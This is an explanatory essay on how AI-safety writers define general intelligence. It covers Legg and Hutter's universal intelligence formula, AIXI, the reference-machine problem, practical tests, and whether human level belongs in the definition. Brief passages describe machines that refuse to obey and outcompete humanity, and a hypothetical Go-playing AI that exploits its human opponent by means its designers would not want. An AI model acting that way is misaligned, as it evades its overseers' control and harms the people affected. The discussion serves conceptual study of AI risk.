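# Defining general intelligence in artificial agents, and whether human level is the right yardstick

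## What do AI-safety writers mean by general intelligence?

In machines, general intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals across many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with that capacity, and most people who use the term add that the system must do about as well as a human. Both breadth and human-level performance come up constantly in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating the two as the same thing, when a system can have either without the other.

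That confusion extends beyond newcomers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

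The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future weapons. Around 2002, the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the term to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who needed a title for a book they were editing and thought "Real AI" was too provocative. Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he then spread the term and heard about Gubrud's paper only later.

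### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that receives information from its surroundings and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rules that determine how well it is doing. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the starting point for most later discussions, illustrates these terms with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. It gives the player an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (a dollar or nothing).

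With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other policy does better. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing "one" earns an average of 18 cents a round, while always guessing "two" earns 81. An intelligent agent that isn't told about the bias works it out after a number of rounds and changes its guess to "two".

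The agent learns what its goal is through the reward. People can explain goals to each other in words, but this rarely works with a dog, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every machine understands language. So they built the goal into the environment. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and anything can earn reward, from winning a game to solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter do require some goal. An agent without one might be intelligent in an abstract way, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no effect on anything.

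A narrow AI performs well only on the tasks its makers built or trained it for. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. A narrow AI can still be powerful. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), described narrow AI as operating "at human levels or better" at its particular function.

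Generality comes in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm later broke records in chess, and the same algorithm could play Atari video games, but it still couldn't go to the store for milk. Humans are much more general, though not completely so, and Goertzel concedes that the "general" in AGI is a misnomer if taken literally, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

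### Three informal definitions

Legg and Hutter looked for common ground among ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, including W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems". The definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment. They treat intelligence as a matter of succeeding, which implies a goal, though not any particular one. They also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual knew the environment fully in advance. From these shared features, Legg and Hutter drew their widely quoted definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a mathematical formula. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this definition among those closest to a consensus.

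Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. They also had to decide how quickly an agent must succeed, since an adult can do more than a child but the child may learn faster. Solving a hard problem immediately may only show experience, they argue, and blind trial and error will solve it eventually, so they judge intelligence by whether an agent adapts as fast as the problem allows.

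Goertzel had published a similar definition in 1993. He restates it in *Intelligence, Mind* as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". On this definition, a system is more intelligent if it can achieve more complex goals in more complex environments. A later version adds "using limited computational resources". Luke Muehlhauser quotes that version in *What is AGI?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Alongside it, he quotes the phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" from Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders.

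Optimization, for Yudkowsky, means steering events toward outcomes the agent prefers. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue. "Efficient" accounts for cases like natural selection, which works across any number of domains, having designed both hive-building bees and dam-building beavers, but needed millions of live trials to do it. Yudkowsky calls evolution unbelievably stupid by human standards, a judgment that would be hard to justify under a definition that counted only results.

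Researchers disagree about whether resources belong in the definition. Legg and Hutter called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". The AI researcher Pei Wang quotes this remark in *A General Theory of Intelligence* and rejects it, because he thinks intelligence consists in coping with too little knowledge and too few resources. The charge of superfluity has some merit, since every real machine runs on limited hardware. Its achievements therefore already reflect those limits, and anyone who cares about efficiency can write it into the goal. But the definitions differ on systems that succeed by using vast resources. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. Needing that much data counts against a system that performs well under Yudkowsky's definition, but not under Legg and Hutter's.

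### Why novelty matters

Muehlhauser uses the term "Kludge AI" for a system made by joining the world's best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. It might show something like the pattern that IQ tests pick up in humans, where abilities rise and fall together, because extra hardware would improve many of its component programs at once. Yet it would not have general intelligence, because it would have nothing to apply to a problem that none of its components covered, and what one component had learned would not necessarily help another.

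So evidence of generality has to come from tasks outside an agent's list of accomplishments, however long that list is. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site gives an everyday example. Alice memorizes the routes from her new house to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map of the town. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth is much better off if a road closes or they both have to go somewhere new.

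In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, turned this into a distinction between two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately. Ngo compared this to electricity, a very general technology that still required engineers to design every appliance that used it. In the generalization-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training by drawing on experience of other things. Ngo's example was GPT-2, an early language model that beat specialized programs at several language tasks although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a text. Humans also generalize in this way, since almost nothing in our evolution or childhood resembles the work that adults get paid for.

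The job of chief executive illustrates the difference. Training an AI directly for it would take a great deal of data, since the learning methods of 2020 often needed billions of steps even for far simpler tasks, but there have not been many chief executives to learn from. The job is also hard to simulate, because decisions such as whom to hire and which market to enter depend on the company's industry, size and culture, on its rivals and its government, and on how all of these will change over decades. Ngo therefore expects developers to train AI systems on other tasks with plentiful data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and expects the systems to apply those skills to running a company.

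Not everyone agrees that generalization is needed. Eric Drexler has argued that the task-based approach will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo is skeptical, but accepts that it will make substantial progress where data is plentiful, as with self-driving cars. The boundary between the task-based approach and generalization is also blurry. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained by playing itself and then faced opponents with quite different styles, which could count as one task or two.

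Testing for novelty has become easier since then. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea of a Kludge AI. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

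One reason to heed the warning is that novelty takes several forms. In the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan drew out three aspects of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. Ngo thinks they are connected, because in each case memorized rules are no longer enough and the system has to do more with less. The chief executive needs all three, but a benchmark of small, self-contained worlds tests the first two much better than the third.

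### Being able and being inclined

Ngo's report credits Legg with defining intelligence as being able to perform well at many different kinds of cognitive task, which is not quite what Legg wrote. A reader posting as Linch pointed this out in 2021 and gave the example of a child who fills in a pattern-completion test without any interest in it. The child's score is a poor measure of what the child can do, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how well the child achieves their own goals.

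Ngo answered that the rewording was deliberate and nearly harmless. Because the reward is part of the environment, each environment is already a task with a goal. The agent's body is also part of the environment, so a stronger robot doesn't count as a smarter one, and the word "cognitive" rules out physical strength more plainly. Linch mostly accepted this but objected that if intelligence is defined as success across environments, becoming smarter can never leave an agent worse off overall, which should be an empirical question. Linch's counterexample was an agent that does well because it can prove it is unintelligent and is therefore trusted more. Ngo liked the example and agreed that a definition based on mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful than one based on outcomes. Nobody has such a definition yet. In the Filan interview, Ngo described general intelligence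 as a pointer to a concept that we roughly recognize without knowing how it works.

A more consequential distinction is between ability and motivation. A system might know how to run a company but have no tendency to run one. An early draft of the report noted that Legg's definition mixes the ability to understand how to do a task with the motivation to apply that ability, and it used "intelligence" only for the ability. The final argument still depends on both. Ngo lists as separate premises that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans and that those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals.

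Definitions of AGI often don't specify whether a system must act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on task performance leave open whether results that a user elicits with a prompt are enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats "autonomous goal-pursuit" as a separate definition from those about doing economically valuable work. A high test score is therefore much stronger evidence for Ngo's premise about intelligence than for the one about autonomy.

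### Why not consciousness, or likeness to humans?

Safety writers care about this capacity because humans run the planet by using their intelligence to coordinate large societies and build advanced technology. If machines became better at those things and did not want to obey, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument. It depends on what the machines can bring about, not on whether they feel anything.

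Breadth matters here as much as skill. AlphaGo's goal was to win at Go, but it could plan only in terms of legal moves. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* describes a hypothetical general AI with the same goal, which could learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when tired, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and that certain internet services can place calls. Each new domain it learns gives it more ways to reach the goal, including ways its designers never considered and would not have liked.

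Consciousness would also make a poor criterion. Legg and Hutter complain that definitions that appeal to consciousness, imagination or creativity replace one undefined word with another. In 1997, Gubrud wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that generally intelligent systems need not be "conscious" so long as they could replace human brains in tasks like running a factory or planning a battle. Even so, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they are really asking whether a machine has a soul.

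Likeness to humans fails for a different reason. Memory and arithmetic once seemed distinctive of the human mind, but they turned out to be trivial for computers. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept that could cover dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, whatever their senses and hardware.

### Human level as a second condition

None of the three informal definitions uses humans as a standard, but definitions of AGI usually do. Gubrud's definition covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". When Filan asked Ngo what AGI is, Ngo began with AI that performs as well as humans, or comparably, on a wide range of tasks. In notes on a 2022 introductory course in AI safety, a student posting as Sophia defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of environments. A few paragraphs later, Sophia defines AGI as AI "on par with humans in a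 wide range of tasks", without giving an argument for adding the human standard.

Generality and human-level performance are separate conditions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's article, that the first large language models were general though barely articulate. The *general intelligence* entry says people merge the two ideas because we know of only one species with this kind of intelligence, so we identify the capacity with that species' overall level of performance. But evolution also gave humans specialized equipment for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without that equipment might be weaker than ours in every area and still learn a huge variety of subjects. The entry concludes that nobody should use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Many writers do anyway, including Muehlhauser, and some have practical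 reasons for wanting a human-level standard.

Goertzel, who did more than anyone to popularize the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". It is also vague, because people differ enormously in education, culture and the tools they have. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed set of tasks or budget of resources for comparing a machine with "a human". But definitions that don't refer to humans have problems too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-based definitions because human cognition isn't really general, then rejects Legg and Hutter's as unachievable because their range of environments includes everything computable. Can anyone measure breadth without comparing machines to people? If not, which people should we use, on which tasks, and with how much time and money? And what should we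 call a system that is far above every human at some of those tasks and below a child at others?

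## Can general intelligence be defined without mentioning humans?

General intelligence can be defined without mentioning humans, at least in theory. Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula that refers only to agents, environments and computer programs. It assigns every possible agent a number, which they called its universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate that number exactly, and it depends on a choice of computer that the formula leaves open. Still, few definitions are as precise about what "a wide range of environments" means, and researchers were still building on and disputing this one in 2026.

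### Scoring an agent in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns, starting with the environment. This produces a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. An agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is a rule that does the same for each possible next observation and reward. What is inside the agent doesn't matter, so it could be a program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

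Each reward lies between 0 and 1, but adding up the rewards doesn't settle which of two agents is better, because the ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from rewards, usually shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay, but someone has to choose the percentage. At 5% a round, an agent won't plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks will require planning further ahead than any chosen percentage allows.

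Legg and Hutter avoided this choice by building the timing into the environments. They allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment, written V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward there. Suppose the coin game from earlier gave a reward of ½ for a correct guess in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. With two fair coins, an agent that always guessed "one" would then have a value of 0.5.

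### Combining all the environments

The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A broader set would include environments with no finite description. No computer could run these as tests, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction is milder than it sounds. Coin games qualify because their probabilities are easy to compute, even though nobody can compute how a coin will land, and no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

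There are infinitely many of these environments, and equal weights over an infinite list cannot add up to one, so some environments have to count for more than others. This is also why the "no free lunch" theorem, which assumes equal weights, does not apply. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

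An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for the first five values of k. We mark 58 as wrong only because "add two" is a simpler rule. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has the same problem all the time, since many hypotheses fit whatever it has seen so far. If a measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

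More intelligent agents won't do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be answering "Yes", but the man plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still want a measure that favors the intelligent player, because intelligence is about choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

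The weights depend on how complicated an environment is, rather than how difficult it is, because an agent's hypotheses are about the environment. An environment could have an enormously complicated structure and still be easy, if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

To measure how complicated something is, Legg and Hutter use its Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has a high one, because there is usually no way to produce it that is much shorter than writing it out. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit could be a 0 or a 1, so it doubles the number of possible programs, and Legg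 and Hutter halve the weight to match. An environment of complexity K therefore has a weight of 2^(−K), and an agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here is a toy version with only three environments and two agents, a generalist and a specialist.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
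|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.15 from A, 0.0625 from B and almost nothing from C, for a total of about 0.213. The specialist performs perfectly in C, but C has so little weight that the specialist's total is about 0.001. Simple environments dominate the sum, so an agent that fails in them can't make up the loss by excelling in complex ones.

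### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks familiar kinds of agents sensibly. Apart from agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. A random agent collects some reward because some environments reward any action, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Like the specialist above, Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which has a fairly long description and so carries little weight.

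A very basic learning program ranks above Deep Blue in general intelligence. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can use some regularity in almost every environment. The ranking seems right if we take "general" literally, since Deep Blue can't learn anything at all, though many people would hesitate to call the program more intelligent than the machine that beat Kasparov.

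Two more agents show how scores rise with flexibility. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner misses this pattern because its table doesn't link one action to the last, but a version that remembers two rounds will find it. Another environment works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns more than five times as much as two rounds of rest. An agent that looks only one round ahead stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents would score higher, and they leave open how well a human would do.

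AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter first described in 2000, gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit the history so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It works out what each course of action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need exact Kolmogorov complexities and an impossible amount of calculation. Its top score isn't independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

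*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a mostly Google DeepMind team that includes both Legg and Hutter, still uses that theory as a reference point. It places machine intelligence on a continuum with "Universal AI" as the endpoint. But for systems that somebody might actually build, it returns to human comparisons, informally characterizing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

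### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity has to be measured relative to a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a machine that resembles the programming language Lisp. Environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs on it and so count for more, while a machine like Prolog would give more weight to environments built from logical rules.

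Legg and Hutter took some comfort from the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it is first given a translator. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of a translator, which stays the same whatever we are measuring. A short translator makes little difference to the complexity of a file with a million bits.

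The choice of machine can matter a great deal for universal intelligence, because the complexities are exponents. If a second machine has a special short instruction for environment C, the complexities of the three environments could become 3, 4 and 1 bits. The generalist would then score 0.075 + 0.031 + 0.05, or about 0.156, and the specialist would score 0.5. This reverses their ranking, although neither agent has changed. The complexities of the other two environments changed by only one bit each, while C's fell by nine bits, which multiplied its weight by 512.

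Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their results, which they call "entirely negative", undercut a measure that Hutter had helped to invent. One proof takes the first action AIXI would choose and constructs an environment that always gives zero reward to agents that start with that action and maximum reward to agents that don't. A program can simulate this environment, so some reference machine gives it nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and agents that start with any other action score close to 1.

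Another proof shows that we can choose any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and find a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent does what the chosen agent would do, but gives no more reward after the first deviation. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, any agent that deviates loses nearly all its reward.

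The same trick ruins an AIXI that uses the rigged machine for its own reasoning. It starts out nearly certain that disobedience will be disastrous, and it never sees evidence to the contrary, because the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. So it obeys unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict a string of bits, and the threat keeps AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of them right, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin.

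They also proved that every agent is "Pareto optimal" across the computable environments, which means that no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's action and punishes the second's. I think this is their most important result for defining generality, since it implies that breadth alone can't rank agents and that the ranking has to come from how the environments are weighted.

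Legg and Hutter (2006) had already listed the choice of machine as a weakness in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They expected that the choice among simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, though it could matter for agents less complex than the machine itself. The 2015 proofs don't refute this expectation, because they rely on machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural.

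Nobody has yet defined what makes a machine natural. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. The requirement also might not exclude much, because by Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine rigged to favor a policy as simple as doing nothing doesn't need a long translator in either direction. Markus Müller had earlier studied how easily machines simulate one another, hoping to find a favored set, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

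Prediction depends much less on the choice of machine than action does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that for a system that only predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, whereas AIXI can have no such guarantee. A predictor sees what happened even when its guess was wrong, but an agent may never find out what would have followed from an action it avoided.

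Several papers from 2026 therefore offer only limited help with the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the specific choice matters little once everyone agrees on a suitable machine, but its argument concerns prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that guarantees for trained predictors keep their form when the machine changes, though their constants can grow exponentially with the length of the program that translates between machines. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that a mixture over all of them still belongs to the same family of predictors.

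*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) concludes that the measure is "highly subjective". That is a fair criticism of the claim that Υ is an absolute score, because a score means nothing unless the machine is named, and an adversarial choice of machine can produce almost any ranking. But an arbitrary choice need not be adversarial. If researchers fix a simple machine before they know which agents they will test, they are unlikely to pick one that favors environments where any agent that moves is punished. Legg and Veness add that an agent as powerful as AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first practice on sample environments, because it would learn which kinds are common.

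Someone still has to judge which possible worlds should count. Legg and Veness suggest that this could be done openly, by designing a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that the weight of each challenge matches the chance of meeting it. The measure would then be less universal and more useful, and it still wouldn't mention humans. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the informal definition as one of many that tie intelligence to good decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

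### Incomputable, behavioral and tied to reward

Even with the machine fixed, no program can calculate Υ. We can show that an environment has a complexity of at most 500 bits by finding a 500-bit program for it. To be sure no shorter program exists, we would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, but some may run forever without our being able to tell.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all. Nobody can check that, so in practice they test for many particular regularities. If they had defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. I find this a convincing defense of the definition, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a particular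 system has reached some level of general intelligence.

Computable substitutes exist, but each has a drawback. A common replacement for K is Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) use a version of it in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* and propose sampling environments from a language for describing games. They accept that limiting the test to games makes it biased and less general. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the sum computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

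Another objection is that the formula measures only behavior. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It would seem intelligent, but most people feel that it isn't. The objection applies fully to universal intelligence, because Leike and Hutter proved that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to any agent, including AIXI. The table needs only the agent's actions for a finite number of initial steps, because later rewards add very little to the score.

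Legg and Hutter answer that a system with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that how it does so is irrelevant to what it can do. They give the same answer to John Searle's argument that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Such a lookup table couldn't exist in practice, which helps their case. With ten possible combinations of observation and reward per step, a table covering just 20 steps would need about 10²⁰ entries. The formula leaves out computing time and cost, so it doesn't penalize the table for its size.

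This answer seems right to me for judging what a machine could do to the world. But it works only for the full definition, which covers every computable environment, so the table has no unfamiliar ones to fail in. A real test uses a finite sample of environments, and a system that had memorized the sample could score high and be useless everywhere else. Anyone who builds a test therefore has to account for lookup tables, even if the definition doesn't need to exclude them.

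The reliance on reward raises a more philosophical worry, because the universe has no built-in points like those a chess program can receive for winning. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that issues rewards based on the environment's state. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. They don't put it under the agent's control, because the perfect agent would then just give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

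Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object in *Open Ended Intelligence* that this picture assumes an agent with a clear boundary and a settled standard of success. They think general intelligence begins earlier, with working out which problems to solve, and that goals can take shape gradually while agents interact. Giving the agent every goal at once would not fix this, because progress toward some goals would set back others.

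The measure does seem to omit where goals come from, since an agent could have a very high Υ without ever having formed a goal of its own. But Weinbaum and Veitas also say that their alternative can "never be spoken of clearly", and it is hard to see how to use it to compare two systems. For many practical questions, how well a system pursues the goals it is given matters more than their origin.

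Other writers try to remove goals from the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying the goals. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same computability problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six definitions and prefers those based on prediction, but finds that they don't explain how predictions lead to useful behavior. It therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which reintroduces something very like a goal.

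### Turning the formula into a test

The first serious attempt to approximate Υ was Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated programs at random, one bit at a time, and ran each program as an environment, which avoided having to compute any complexities. A particular ten-bit program is twice as likely to turn up as a particular eleven-bit one, so a plain average of the agent's scores gives each program roughly the right weight. The drawback is that the test gives only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's complexity.

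They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added a ninth symbol that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single round. One bit in each program determined whether to flip the sign of all the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

They then tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked only the average reward for each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its lead when the episodes were shorter. Its score rose consistently with more planning, but a longer memory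 for context stopped helping beyond a certain point.

The ranking also held under several changes to the reference machine, such as different numbers of symbols and a different order for observations and rewards. This is encouraging, but it barely tests the problem that Leike and Hutter later described, because all the variants were close relatives of BF. Legg and Veness called their result "one data point". Agreement with researchers' expectations also cannot show that a measure is correct. The result does show that a computer can run a test loosely based on the formula and get sensible answers for simple agents.

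Related tests leave out interaction so that difficulty can be controlled. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. It rates each question's difficulty by the Levin complexity of the underlying pattern, which takes a lot of computation to find. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion others. Both they and Legg and Hutter also consider the C-test incomplete because the test-taker never has to act or explore.

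*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a new version of the test that uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are now prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length depends on the probability the model assigns to it, given the start of the sequence, so a common phrase takes fewer bits than an odd one. The test adds to this length the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to reach the answer. The short prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough to continue the sample sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro.

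A question qualifies only if no comparably short prompt leads to a different answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c doesn't qualify, because the next letter could be c if each letter appears one more time than the one before, or d if every letter after the first appears twice. The method starts with the rule and builds the question from it, so a fairly weak model can certify questions that much stronger models can't solve.

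Hernández-Orallo gave the first set of questions to twelve language models. Their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.76 with an existing index of AI capability from the research group Epoch. These are strong results for a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on how well any person or machine has performed. The questions are still sequences to complete, so they don't test exploration or long-term planning.

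This test still depends partly on humans. Hernández-Orallo chose language models partly because they tie the reference machine to human culture, which earlier tests had tried to exclude. The list of Mediterranean countries has a short description only for a machine that has learned from a great deal of human writing, and an intelligent agent that had never encountered any would see five arbitrary strings of letters.

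## Is there good reason to define it by human level?

Human level is a convenient landmark for AGI, but it is hard to justify as part of the definition of general intelligence. There are four respectable arguments for including it. First, humans are the only clear example of general intelligence. Second, a definition needs some range of tasks, and the human range is the one we understand. Third, machines that match humans could take over human work. Fourth, human minds may have crossed a threshold beyond which they can learn anything learnable. Most of these arguments support something weaker than a human bar, such as a list of tasks or a forecast about jobs. The threshold argument would support a stronger conclusion if it were sound, and two of the most prominent people in AI argued over a version of it in December 2025.

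### The only clear example

When people can't define something, they often point to an example. They could talk sensibly about water long before chemists worked out its composition, because they could point to a lake. General intelligence may be in the same position. Dan Hendrycks and Meredith Ringel Morris each led a team that wrote a well-known definition of AGI. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by their critics Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, both teams defend the human standard on the grounds that humans are the only example of generality we have. Humans also show that this much generality is possible, whereas nobody can build AIXI.

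We can't tell from a single sample which of its features matter. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser illustrates this with chess. In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. This was a natural inference, since any human who plays excellent chess can also do a great many other things, but Deep Blue played excellent chess and couldn't do them. Newell's team had warned that there might be some trick to chess, a simple and supremely effective device as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg.

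Legg and Hutter warn, from research on testing animals, that human testers tend to favor human senses, movements and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a tester who used only pictures would underrate them. The same bias could affect tests of machines, which could be much less like us than rats are.

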